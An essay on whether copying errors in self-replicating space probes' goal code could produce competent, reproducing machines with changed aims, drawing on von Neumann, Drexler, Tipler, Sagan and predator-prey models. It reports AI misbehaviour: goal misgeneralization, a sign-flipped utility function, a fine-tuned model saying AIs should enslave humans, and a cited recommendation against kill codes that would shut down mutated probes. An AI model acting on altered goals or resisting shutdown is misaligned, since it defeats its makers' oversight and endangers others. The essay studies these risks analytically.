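# Whether random errors in goal code can produce viable mutants with changed values

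## What counts as a viable mutant with changed values

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself from materials it finds around it. John von Neumann gave the basic plan in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. One part of the machine builds whatever a stored instruction describes, and another part copies the instruction for the offspring. Writers on space travel took up the idea because a civilisation would only have to build the first generation of probes to have the whole galaxy explored, as Wiley noted in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011). They have also argued since the early 1980s over whether mutated probes would turn on their makers.

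A machine that inherits its instructions also inherits any errors in them. Much of the instructions would describe hardware, but some part, the goal code, determines what the machine pursues. Random errors in goal code may break the machine, but they may also occasionally leave one that is competent, can copy itself, and pursues something its builders never chose. Nobody has measured how often this happens in a real self-replicating machine, so the evidence must come from related cases such as edited computer programs, living things and damaged language models.

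### One wrong bit

Suppose a probe on an asteroid is finishing its offspring. Its goal code includes a table of what various things are worth, and the entry for surveying a new planet is 5, stored as the four bits 0101. The copier writes one bit of the table wrongly, no check catches it, and the offspring departs.

An offspring with an error in its goal code may behave exactly as its parent would have. If the wrong bit is in an entry that the planning program never reads, or changes a 5 to a 4 where no decision depends on the difference, the error is neutral, meaning that it causes no measured change in behaviour. Another error may break the offspring. For example, the planning program may halt at an entry it cannot parse, or keep running and burn all the fuel in the first week.

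A probe may also work but be unable to copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) uses the term "fertility test" for checking whether a daughter device can make further copies. An error that breaks a probe or makes it infertile is lethal because the line ends with that probe, though an infertile probe with a harmful goal could still do damage while it lasted.

The remaining possibility is a value mutant. This is a viable machine, meaning one that can operate and make working copies of itself, but the error makes it pursue something different from its parent, and it passes the difference on. Computers commonly use the leftmost bit of a number for its sign, and in that scheme flipping the bit turns 5 (0101) into −3 (1101). The offspring now avoids the new planets its parent sought, and its own offspring will do the same because they receive the same table.

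To produce a value mutant, an error must change the machine's aim while sparing its competence and its ability to copy itself. Machine-learning research on goal misgeneralization already has a test for competence without the right aim. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned to fetch a coin from a fixed place. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent may travel competently to the wrong position, which is a different failure from taking no useful action. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) adds that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, while its behaviour fits some other goal. Training causes these failures, not copying errors, but the same test applies. A probe that could still survey planets but steadily does something else has probably acquired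 a new aim, while one that drifts in circles has not.

The condition that is easiest to overlook is that the mutant must still copy itself, because the goal code may be what keeps the copying going. In von Neumann's plan, a control mechanism triggers copying whatever the machine is for. But a probe that copies itself only because its planner finds copies useful may lose its reason to copy when its goal changes. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, including their own survival. Making copies is plausibly another of these means, which gives some reason to think that mutants would often still have a reason to copy themselves. An exception is a probe whose new goal is to switch itself off as soon as possible, which would leave no descendants.

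### The expected number of mutants

Let R be the number of copyings, u the chance that a copy carries an uncorrected error in its goal code, and g the viable share, meaning the fraction of those errors that produce a value mutant. The expected number of value mutants is then

M = R × u × g

Wiley puts the number of copyings in a mission to explore the galaxy at about one per star, or 100 billion, so R = 10^11. If u is 10^-9, or one faulty goal code in a billion copies, the mission launches about 100 probes with faulty goal code. If one error in a hundred yields a value mutant (g = 10^-2), M is 1. Because M is an average, the chance of at least one mutant is 1 − e^-1, about 63%, if the errors occur independently. If g is 10^-8 instead, M falls to 10^-6, or one mutant per million missions on average.

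These numbers are illustrative, and u in particular could be far off. Bacteria miscopy about one nucleotide (one letter of DNA) in 10^9, according to the National Academies' *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator*. That rate is per letter, while u is per whole copy, so it doesn't justify setting u at a billionth. If each bit in a million-bit goal code has a one-in-a-billion chance of being miscopied, u is about 10^-3, and even a g of 10^-8 then brings M back to 1.

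Engineers have good ways to reduce u. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes error-detecting and error-correcting codes as one of several barriers to evolution in self-replicating machines, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats protecting the stored description as enough to rule out an accumulation of errors. Freitas and Merkle describe halting construction whenever a checksum, a short number computed from the whole program, fails to match. Such measures reduce the number of faulty copies, but they don't determine what a faulty copy does after passing every check, which is the question about g.

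M also counts only the first mutant in each line. M = 1 is less reassuring than it looks because a value mutant makes copies of itself, and a single one may give rise to a large population.

### Where the goal sits

The size of g presumably depends on how the machine stores its goal. The probe above kept its goal in a separate table, but a formula that scores outcomes would also work. Flipping each bit of 0101 in turn gives 4, 7, 1 and −3. All four are valid numbers, so the planner can still plan after any of these flips. An error in the label of an entry, or in the punctuation of a formula, could well stop it from planning.

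In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong treats this arrangement as the easy case. If a program contains an explicit utility function (a formula that scores outcomes), someone could replace it, and the agent would pursue the new one with the same planning and data analysis. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar distinction for agents that plan using separate models of how the world works and what is rewarded. A fault in the world model makes such an agent clumsy, while a systematic bias in the reward model makes it plan well towards the wrong goal. Improving the world model can then make matters worse.

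A goal can also be a text that a competent reader interprets. The nearest present-day example, though an imperfect one, is OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's language models should behave and under which a model should follow the "letter and spirit" of instructions with higher authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation". Its main readers are people, and the models get their behaviour from training. A probe that consulted a written charter before each decision would depend far more directly on that text.

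Most one-letter errors in such a charter would be misspellings that a competent reader could easily understand. A few would make a different word. In ASCII, the standard code for English characters, the letters e and d differ by a single bit, so "mine the asteroids" can turn into "mind the asteroids", and the reader must work out from the rest of the charter which was meant. Many errors would probably be neutral, especially if the text repeats itself. An error would probably give the reader a new aim only if the altered sentence makes sense and nothing else in the text contradicts it.

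Armstrong groups neural networks with humans as cases that lack a clear and separate utility function. A network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, may support both what the system can do and what it tends to do. An error may therefore disturb both, and nobody can identify in advance which bits encode the goal.

### Brittle machines and separable aims

People who expect g to be tiny usually start from the brittleness of complicated machines. A random change to an engine or a program is much more likely to stop it than to make it good at something else. Freitas and Merkle argue that this applies to replicators. An evolved organism descends from a long series of small changes, each of which left something alive, so other viable organisms tend to be one mutation away. A human designer can reach a working machine without going through such a series, so nothing ensures that the designs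 one random error away will also work. They conclude that random physical errors in such machines "would be unlikely to leap to viable points". They also cite the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who regards a self-replicating system that can evolve as different from one that merely replicates, and harder to build.

This is a good argument about hardware, but it is less certain to apply to errors in goal code. The Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, a comment on Drexler's paper, points out that variation occurs in the stored description, not in the body, so viability depends on whether a small change to the description can produce another workable design. If the description is highly compressed, one changed bit might replace every quarter-inch pipe in a machine, along with its fittings and valves, with a half-inch one, and the pipes would still fit. A changed number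 in a goal table is a clearer example, since no other part has to fit it.

On the contrary view, aims and abilities are separable, so an error can change one and spare the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives the starkest example in *Hyperexistential separation*. A cosmic ray flips the sign of an AI system's utility function, and the system, with its abilities intact, works towards the worst outcomes by its old standard instead of the best. He compares a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 with a closely related design that gets −34. But he says a single bit has such vast results only in an "otherwise poor design". Freitas and Merkle also quote Yudkowsky in support of brittleness, on human designs as containing "precise patterns that break easily". The two views are compatible, because nearly all of a machine's neighbours in design could be broken while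 one or two are competent and have reversed goals. The proportion between these two groups is g.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012, is the general form of the separability claim. It holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it can have. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

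Armstrong likewise defends the thesis as a claim about "possible states" and declines to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. The thesis therefore cannot settle the size of g, which depends on how many of the designs one copying error away from the original are competent and fertile and have a different aim. The thesis could be true even if every competent probe with a different aim differed from the original in a million bits, in which case no single copying error would produce one.

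Some deny that the separation is realistic. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If something similar holds for systems that acquire knowledge and values in the same training, errors that damage their aims should often damage their skills too, and g for learned weights should be low. The argument applies much less to a probe whose goal an engineer has deliberately put in a separate table.

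### A lost restraint is not a new aim

Suppose the probe's goal code also contains a rule against mining inhabited worlds, and an error deletes the rule. The probe now mines wherever the ore is good. This could be a catastrophe for the inhabitants, but the probe still has its parent's goal and has only lost a restraint. The error is neither neutral nor lethal, and the probe is not a value mutant, so cases like this need a separate count.

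The distinction matters for language models because much of their safety training teaches restraint. OpenAI describes the hard rules in its Model Spec as mostly prohibitions. If a damaged model answers a request it used to refuse, a prohibition has stopped working, which is weak evidence that the model has gained a new goal.

A model's restraint and its broader disposition can each change without the other, as Betley, Warncke and colleagues found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They further trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The resulting model still typically refused explicitly harmful requests, but it gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Models trained instead to stop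 refusing complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad change.

Even the insecure-code model doesn't have a clear new aim. Betley and colleagues call its behaviour "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and they produced it by deliberate training, not by random damage. Armstrong informally credits an agent with a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, which is a usable standard here. By that standard, a mutated probe has a new aim if it consistently reaches the same outcome wherever it starts, and its parent did not seek that outcome. A random error in a text or a set of weights is unlikely to produce such an aim, because it would have to replace the old aim with something coherent, whereas an error can remove a restraint just by stopping a rule from working.

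## Von Neumann's automaton and engineered replicators

In von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, the parts that carry out reproduction are separate from the parts that do everything else. In theory, an error can therefore change what the machine does without affecting its ability to reproduce. But people who have thought about engineering real replicators mostly expect copying errors to break them, and some have proposed designing them so that every error is fatal.

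### How the automaton copies itself

Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir containing large numbers of floating parts of about a dozen simple kinds, such as girders, switches and muscles. Three components carry out reproduction. A is a constructor that reads a description of a machine and assembles that machine from the floating parts. B is a copier that duplicates a description without interpreting it. C is a controller that switches A and B on in the right order. The description is a chain of parts that works like a tape, where a link with a side piece stands for a one and a bare link stands for a zero.

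In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, reproduction takes three steps:

1. C switches on A, which reads the tape and builds the machine it describes.
2. C switches on B, which copies the tape and inserts the copy into the new machine.
3. C cuts the new machine loose.

None of the three components can reproduce alone. But if the tape describes all three, together they produce another A, B and C with a copy of the tape, which can go through the same steps. Von Neumann then added a fourth component, D, which can be any machine. He called it F in the 1948 lecture and D in lectures in Illinois the following year. If φ(X) is the tape that describes X, the full machine is (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D), and so is its offspring.

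The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions for A to follow and once as a string for B to copy. A could not build the offspring's tape from instructions on the tape, because the tape would then need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain a description of that description, and so on. B avoids this regress by copying the tape without interpreting it. A tape is also much easier to copy than a machine, because it is a single line, while a machine's parts connect in all directions. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. In 1948, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, von Neumann remarked that his instruction functions roughly as a gene does.

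Because of this double use, some errors pass to later generations and others don't. If A misreads a correct tape, the offspring has a wrong part, but B still copies the tape correctly and the grandchildren are normal. If B miscopies the tape, the offspring is normal because A built it from the parent's correct tape. The fault first shows in the grandchildren, and their descendants inherit it.

The delay would matter to anyone inspecting a replicator's daughters, because a daughter with a faulty tape would behave normally. Inspectors would have to check the tape or the daughter's own offspring to find the fault. The probe whose table entry changed from 5 to −3 behaved differently at once, but only because its planner consults the copied table directly.

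### An error in each part

Von Neumann used "mutation" to mean a random change to one element anywhere in the machine or its tape. If the change is in the working A, B or C, the machine usually fails to reproduce itself completely. For instance, a damaged C may switch on A and B at the wrong time or fail to join the offspring to its tape. If the change is in the tape's description of A, B or C, the machine builds an offspring with a defective part, and that offspring is sterile.

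A change in the description of D gives the offspring an altered machine, D′, but leaves its A, B and C intact. The offspring therefore still reproduces, and its descendants also have D′. Yinusa and Nehaniv, in *Study of inheritable mutations in von Neumann self-reproducing automata*, changed the tape of a simulated von Neumann automaton at several points and followed the inherited changes through later generations.

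Von Neumann regarded this as a merit. He suggested making heritable mutation part of the definition of self-reproduction to exclude growing crystals, which also make more of themselves but which nobody would class with organisms. He still expected most mutations to kill, saying in the 1948 lecture that changes act "lethally as a rule" and in Illinois that a random mutation would most probably be lethal. In the 1948 lecture he called the replacement of one extra machine by another the "typical non-lethal mutant".

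Von Neumann gave no figures for the proportion of errors that would be non-lethal, which depends on how much of the tape describes D. Suppose that the reproductive machinery (A, B and C) takes up a million bits and D takes up nine million. If errors fall evenly along the tape, nine in ten land in D. A probe with engines, telescopes and planning software could well have a D much larger than its reproductive machinery, in which case most errors would not be lethal in von Neumann's sense. But the mutated D′ may not work. His scheme guarantees only that the machine goes on reproducing, even if, for example, every machine in the line has a broken telescope.

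### McMullin's analysis and a count of mutants

Barry McMullin, who studies artificial life at Dublin City University, argued in 2000 that von Neumann wanted to show how machines could give rise to more complicated machines, as happens in evolution. On that reading, von Neumann intended the design to survive some mutations. Freitas and Merkle read the design the same way and conclude that a safe replicator should have a simpler architecture.

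McMullin's group has also examined a kind of error that von Neumann did not stress. Hasegawa and McMullin (2013) point out in *Analysing the Mutational Pathways of a von Neumann Self-reproducer* that the rule for decoding the tape can mutate, because the rule is part of A and the tape describes A. If the altered A can still reproduce the machine, the machine's descendants will decode the same tape differently.

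This allows a goal to change in a less obvious way. Suppose A uses a look-up table to turn symbols on the tape into parts, and an error changes the entry for a symbol that occurs only in the description of D. In every generation, A, B and C come out right but D comes out wrong. The description of D is unchanged, so comparing it with the original would not reveal the error.

Hasegawa (2015), in *On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping*, tried every possible one-symbol error in a replicator of von Neumann's type. The replicator is a hand-written program for Avida, a software world of self-reproducing programs. Its description has 322 instructions, and each can change into any of 27 others, which gives 8,694 mutants. Hasegawa made each change in both the description and the working program, allowed the mutant twice as long as the original needs to reproduce, and traced its offspring.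 A mutant was viable if its line could grow exponentially.

In the first pass, 871 mutants (10%) were viable and 5,214 (60%) produced no offspring. Hasegawa left the other 2,609 (30%) unclassified because the standard software follows only one of the two offspring at each division. So between 10% and 40% of the errors produced a viable program.

These figures don't give a value for g, because the program only reproduces. It has no D and no goal code, so all the errors fall in the equivalents of A, B and C. The figures do suggest that von Neumann's "as a rule" can leave a sizeable minority of survivors even in the parts where he expected errors to be worst. Hasegawa and McMullin also found, to their surprise, that a single error can turn the program into an ordinary self-copier, which still reproduces, but by inspecting itself rather than decoding a description.

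### Goal code in D

In a replicator built to von Neumann's plan, the description of D would include the goal code and the planning and sensing equipment used to pursue the goal. If the goal is stored in a separate table, an error there doesn't affect A, B, C or the rest of D. The offspring reproduces as before but has a different goal, so the design permits value mutants.

Von Neumann's model also makes viable mutants look easier to produce than they would be in a real machine. His automaton has ready-made parts floating around it, and he left the problem of fuel for later. A probe has to find ore, refine it and power itself. If the planner in D directs that work, reproduction depends on D after all, and a goal error that makes the planner avoid asteroids would stop the probe from reproducing, just as a broken constructor would.

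An engineer could restore the separation by leaving mining and copying to a fixed program under C, so that the planner controls only what the probe does with the rest of its time. The planner's mistakes could then no longer interrupt copying, which would make copying more dependable but also let more probes with faulty goals leave descendants.

### The argument that machines break

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described "replicating assemblers", molecular machines that would build products and more machines like themselves. He later wrote a paper on why machines of this general kind differ from organisms in their capacity to evolve, and Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009) reprints his summary. He says an evolvable system must "with some regularity" tolerate significant, uncoordinated structural changes, and must remain competitive after each one.

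Organisms evolved this tolerance, but designed machines need not have it. An animal born with a longer leg bone grows longer muscles, blood vessels and skin to match. A gearbox doesn't adjust this way. If an error gives one gear larger teeth, the gear next to it must change too, and a single random error won't change both, though a designer can. The physicist Frank Tipler similarly thought that mutant space probes would be stillborn.

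In 1949, von Neumann drew a related contrast between computers and organisms. Engineers tried to design computers to stop at an error so that an operator could find it, whereas an organism bypasses a faulty region and carries on. He said that an organism that had to catch, explain and correct every error would not run for a millisecond.

Von Neumann preferred a tape that lists the steps of construction, like a recipe, to one that lists the parts and how they fit together, like a blueprint. An error early in a recipe can alter the whole body, while a late one may only adjust a detail, so errors in a recipe produce changes of many sizes on which selection can act. Freitas and Merkle therefore suggest using blueprints for replicators that should not evolve. They would also omit von Neumann's universal constructor, which can build whatever the tape describes.

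This is persuasive for gears, bearings and molecular arms, but much weaker for a goal stored as data, because few other parts have to match the goal. If an error changes the code for iron into the code for a metal the refinery can't process, the probe may fail as a mismatched gearbox does. But a change in how much the planner values one known mineral over another requires no adjustment anywhere else.

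Restricting the constructor doesn't help much either. A constructor with a short, fixed list of parts cannot make an oversized gear, but memory has to accept many patterns to be useful. A memory that can store 5 as 0101 can also store −3 as 1101. Even a replicator that can build only one kind of body could therefore inherit any goal that fits in the table. To restrict the goal as well, an engineer would have to build it into the hardware, for example as fixed wiring.

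Drexler's condition is also about evolution, which needs a long series of tolerable changes, while a single value mutant needs only one. If a mission makes 10^11 copies and one in a thousand has an error in its goal code, 10^8 copies have faulty goal code. Even if only one in a million of these is a value mutant, the mission produces about 100 mutants. Machines that tolerate only one error in a million are brittle by ordinary standards, and Drexler could be right that they would never evolve into anything more complicated.

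### Making errors lethal on purpose

Designers can add brittleness to a replicator instead of relying on its natural brittleness. In 2000, the Foresight Institute, which promotes research on nanotechnology, published guidelines developed from a 1999 workshop whose participants included Drexler and Merkle. The guidelines recommend that a device carrying full instructions for building itself keep them encrypted so that a copying error "will randomize its blueprint".

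The replicator would copy the encrypted text and decrypt it only to build. With a suitable cipher, one wrong bit in the encrypted text becomes thousands of wrong bits after decryption. In von Neumann's order of events, the first offspring would still work normally, since its parent built it from a good blueprint. But it would have only gibberish to build from, so its line would end. Under a checksum, by contrast, the faulty blueprint remains usable, and the machine's safety depends on a separate check that has to work and be able to halt construction.

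The protection depends on the cipher, however. A stream cipher combines each bit of the text with one bit of a secret sequence, so a one-bit error before decryption is a one-bit error afterwards, and 5 still becomes −3. A common kind of block cipher scrambles 128 bits at a time. Suppose the goal table has 32 four-bit entries and fills one such block, encrypted separately from everything else. One wrong bit then replaces the table with 32 random values. The planner would accept them because they are all valid numbers, so encryption would have made the error affect the whole table instead of one entry.

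Scrambling is lethal only if it alters something that must be correct for the machine to work. The guideline meets this condition because it requires an error to randomise the whole blueprint, including the descriptions of A, B and C. If at least 1,000 bits in those descriptions must have particular values, the chance that a random string has them all is 2^-1000, or about 10^-301. For errors in the encrypted text, g would then be effectively zero, however the machine stores its goal.

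Encryption of this kind also makes neutral errors lethal, which could ruin many copies that would otherwise work. Suppose a blueprint has 10^12 bits and one bit in 10^9 is wrong after copying. Each copy then has about 1,000 errors. An unencrypted replicator might survive many of them, but practically every encrypted copy would be useless. The method is practical only when copying is already close to perfect, for instance through error-correcting codes. Under the same guidelines, any replicated information should be free of errors.

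Later versions moved away from replicators that carry their own instructions. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, holds that molecular manufacturing doesn't need autonomous replicators. One of the safe designs he lists is a "broadcast architecture", in which a machine stores no instructions and instead receives them, encrypted, from outside. Its offspring would inherit no tape, so they couldn't inherit errors in one. This could suit a factory, but a probe several light years from its builders would wait years for each reply.

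Some errors could pass to offspring even then. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix, who notes that a robot arm with a construction error might build other arms with the same error from an unchanged blueprint. Yudkowsky compares this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Encryption would not stop such a defect, because the instructions are correct. But the defect is less likely than an error in a table to produce new goals. A memory-writing tool that always set one bit wrongly would probably damage much more than the goal, and to pass on the fault it would have to build a working copy of itself with the same fault.

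## Arguments and models about mutated interstellar probes

Tipler's remark that mutant probes would be stillborn came out of a dispute about whether intelligent aliens exist. In 1980 he argued that they do not. He reasoned that self-replicating probes could reach every star in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so any civilisation that had launched them should have a probe in our solar system, and nobody has found one. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when they have had ample time to spread. The argument works only if advanced species build such probes. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, quotes Tipler's view that a species engaged in interstellar communication would "eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor".

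People have since written about mutated probes often to explain the absence of probes or to rebut such an explanation. They mostly discuss how many probes there would be, and only occasionally what the probes would be trying to do.

### The case for never building them

Tipler conceded that probes might mutate. According to Wiley, he answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, and could build in restrictions on faulty reproduction so deep that every mutant would be stillborn. Wiley adds that a checksum might be enough. This argument is about what careful designers could achieve, and it leaves open what mutants would do if the restrictions failed.

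Critics discussed this danger in March 1982 in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters in *Physics Today* replying to a short version of Tipler's argument. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines, which "could malfunction and change their motivations". One might come home with "a suicidal plan to destroy the biosphere". A probe that could carry out such a plan and still copy itself would be a value mutant. Benford gave no reason to expect an error to change a probe's goals rather than break it, and wrote only that "anything could happen". He thought a wise society would keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs (roughly a thousand light years) of home.

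The astronomer Carl Sagan and his co-author William Newman made the best-known version of the case in 1983. They argued that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because the machines would endanger their makers and every species they met. According to Wiley, they feared that a mutant might wipe out the homeworld, or escape any limit on its reproduction and turn the matter of the galaxy into probes.

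These two dangers require different errors. A probe built for exploration would probably need a new aim to attack the homeworld. But it already makes copies of itself, so it could overrun the galaxy if an error only disabled the rule that limits copying. If the number of probes doubles each generation, there is one for each of 100 billion stars after 37 generations, and without a limit the doubling continues. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler did, which makes runaway growth look faster.

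The case for restraint does not depend on g being large, because a cautious builder might refuse to launch probes even if the chance of losing the whole galaxy were very small. But restraint explains the missing probes only if every civilisation is cautious. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilisations are not unified in this way, and that with good enough technology a few individuals could launch a fleet illegally. This is a strong objection to Sagan and Newman's solution to the Fermi paradox, but it does not show that the probes would be safe.

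### Probe copies and cell divisions

Wiley defended Tipler in 2011 by comparing runaway probes to cancer. A galactic mission needs about 10^11 copyings, while a human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never have a malignant tumour. Wiley concludes that the risk of a runaway probe in an entire mission should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, and that engineering could reduce it by many more orders of magnitude, since evolution protected the body without foresight.

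The comparison holds only if copying a probe is about as risky as dividing a cell. Let p be the chance that one probe copying starts a runaway and c the chance that one cell division starts a cancer. The expected number of runaways in a mission, divided by the expected number of cancers in a lifetime, is

(10^11 × p) / (10^16 × c) = 10^-5 × p/c

Wiley's figure of 1/100,000 comes from setting p equal to c. If p is 100,000 times c, the mission is as risky as a human life, and if p is larger than that, the mission is riskier.

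Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, call the comparison incorrect for this kind of reason. A probe would probably have complex software and many components, each comparable to a cell. If it had a million components, and each was as likely to start a runaway as a dividing cell is to start a cancer, the mission's risk would be ten times a person's. But counting components may exaggerate the difference, since most broken parts would not pass their faults to the next generation. A human cell copies about six billion letters of DNA each time it divides, and a probe's stored description could be shorter or longer. Nobody knows p, so the ratio could be above or below 100,000.

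Even a good estimate of p would not give the viable share, because p would combine the chance of an uncorrected error with the chance that the error is dangerous. The formula M = R × u × g separates the two. Cancer rates also reflect defences that act after the error, such as the self-destruction of damaged cells. A cancer cell has lost controls on its existing ability to divide, so it is a better model for a probe that has lost a restraint than for one with a new goal.

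Wiley's figure is also for one mission. In the same paper, he estimates how many missions there have been in the galaxy, and his highest assumptions give about 10^11. If a person develops about one cancer on average, and a mission produces 1/100,000 as many runaways, these missions would have produced about a million runaways. His lowest assumptions are 10,000 missions that each reach only 1% of the stars, which gives an expected total of about a thousandth of a runaway. So even if copying a probe is exactly as safe as a cell division, the comparison does not settle whether the galaxy should contain runaways.

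Wiley also replies that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and would notice that its offspring was abnormal. He suggests dismissing the cancer scenario unless one can imagine it happening to a group of wise and brilliant human explorers. An intelligent parent could be a useful inspector, but in von Neumann's scheme it would see nothing wrong in the behaviour of a daughter with a miscopied tape. The mutant may also be as intelligent as its parent, and it would judge its own behaviour by its altered goals. Wiley's test is sound only if wisdom survives along with intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

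### Probes that eat probes

In the 1982 letters, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj also predicted that some probes would eventually cannibalise others, because a finished probe is a richer source of parts than raw rock. They thought the only real question was how long the code that let probes recognise their siblings would last. They argued from thermodynamics that a system that never fails would need infinite energy. That may rule out perfect copying, but a mission only needs its probes to copy themselves well enough for a few dozen generations.

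In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed a similar scenario. In Wiley's summary, their mutants abandon exploration to hunt normal probes, and food webs of probes may develop. This would slow the spread of probes and might explain why none has reached us. Wiley answers that the predators could not catch their prey. Normal probes spread outwards at top speed, and a predator that arises later must also stop to build copies, so it stays behind the expanding front. Nicholson and Forgan agree, but note that predators could still attack probes that remain in explored systems.

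Forgan's 2019 paper tests the scenario with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. It places 500 stars in the galactic habitable zone, the band of the galaxy thought best suited to life, and joins them into a network along which both kinds of probe can travel. The number of original probes at a star is R and the number of predators is P, both in thousands (this R is not the number of copyings). Apart from travel between stars, the equations are

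dR/dt = 0.6 R (1 − R/20) − 1.333 RP

dP/dt = PR − P

Time is in millions of years. The first term in the upper equation is the growth of the originals, whose number levels off at 20,000 per star as resources run short. The second term is the number that predators consume. In the lower equation, predators increase by eating originals and lose a fixed share of their number to breakdown.

The two populations balance when both rates are zero. Predators hold steady when R = 1, and the originals then hold steady when P is about 0.43. If travel makes little difference, each star ends up with about 1,000 originals and 430 predators. The predators keep the originals 95% below the number the star could support, but a thousand original probes around every star would still leave the Fermi paradox unresolved.

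Forgan's simulations with travel between stars gave mostly similar results. When all stars had the same parameters, the populations oscillated and then settled. When travel was a million times slower, settling took 200 to 400 million years. When growth rates or resources differed from star to star, the total populations kept oscillating, but large numbers of the original probes survived.

The simulations begin with 1,800 originals and 1,000 predators at the first star. Nothing in the equations turns an original into a predator, so the model assumes that a successful mutation has already happened. This favors the predators, which set out alongside their prey, whereas Wiley expects them to start behind. The survival of originals in the simulations is therefore not evidence about how often copying errors would produce a working predator.

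### When predators can also mine

Forgan's predators starve without prey, as foxes do without rabbits. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that a mutated probe would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They write x for the number of originals and y for the number of predators, and use these equations:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

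dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

| Term | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| αx | Growth of the originals, after natural losses | α = 1 |
| βxy | Originals lost to predators | β = 0.5 |
| Bx | Originals that mutate into predators | B = 0.01 |
| δxy | Growth of predators from eating originals | δ = 0.1 |
| γy | Predators that break down | γ = 0.2 |
| Ay | Growth of predators from environmental resources such as ore | A = 0.95 |

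They require α to exceed B, so that the originals can grow when there are no predators, and A to exceed γ, so that predators can grow on ore alone.

The originals die out because nothing ever makes the predators decline. Even without prey, y grows at the rate A − γ, or 0.75 in the example. The first equation is equivalent to dx/dt = x(α − B − βy), so the originals decline whenever y is above (α − B)/β, which is 1.98 here. Once y passes that level, it never falls back, and the originals decline faster and faster. In Forgan's model, by contrast, a shortage of prey starves the predators and gives the originals time to recover.

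Chen and colleagues conclude that mutants would replace the original probes and fill the galaxy, perhaps repeatedly as new predators arise. The total number of probes would still grow exponentially, so the Fermi paradox would remain. Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* instead predicts that predator and prey numbers would oscillate, as happens when predators depend on prey. Both outcomes leave many probes, but the difference matters greatly to the builders, because their original probes survive only if the populations oscillate.

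The extinction result depends on treating the galaxy as well mixed. The term βxy assumes that any predator can meet any original, however far apart they are, so the equations leave out Wiley's point about dispersal. In a model that included both mining and distance, originals might well survive at the expanding front for a long time. The figure of 1.98 predators has no physical meaning, because Chen and colleagues chose the coefficients only to show the general behaviour.

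The viability of the mutants is also an assumption. The condition that A exceeds γ means that mutants can build copies from ore faster than they break down. If mutations happen only during copying, B is roughly α × u × g, where g includes only the errors that produce working predators. With α = 1 and B = 0.01, about one new probe in a hundred would be a working predator. With u = 10^-9 and g = 10^-2, B would instead be about 10^-11.

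Making B that small would hardly change the outcome in the equations, because they allow fractions of a probe, so a hundred-billionth of a predator can appear and start to grow exponentially. In reality there is either a first predator or none, depending on g. Chen and colleagues mention a related problem in ecological models, where a population can shrink to a tiny fraction of an animal and then recover. They also find that the originals still die out when B is zero if a single past mutation has already supplied some predators. Their model therefore describes what a viable mutant could do once it exists.

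How much a predatory probe's goals have changed depends on the original design. Chen and colleagues assume that engineers would program probes to recognise even mutated relatives as "self", and that a predator appears when this recognition fails. Such a predator may still have its parent's goals of collecting materials and making copies, and have lost only the rule against using relatives as material. Chyba and Hand's predators have changed more, because they give up exploration.

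### The warning about a kill code

Chen and colleagues advise against a kill code that would shut a probe down, or stop it from foraging, when it has mutated too far to count as "self". Damaged cells sometimes destroy themselves in a similar way. The kill code would tie foraging to self-recognition, so a single mutation would be more likely to disturb both. Such a mutation might produce a probe that can no longer recognise its relatives or use ore, and therefore feeds only on the original probes.

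This sets A to zero in the equations. Predators then starve when prey is scarce, and the two populations oscillate or settle at a fixed level instead of growing exponentially. Chen and colleagues consider this a failure because they want as many probes as possible. They advise leaving the two systems independent, so that any predators that arise can mine for themselves, out-compete the originals and continue to spread.

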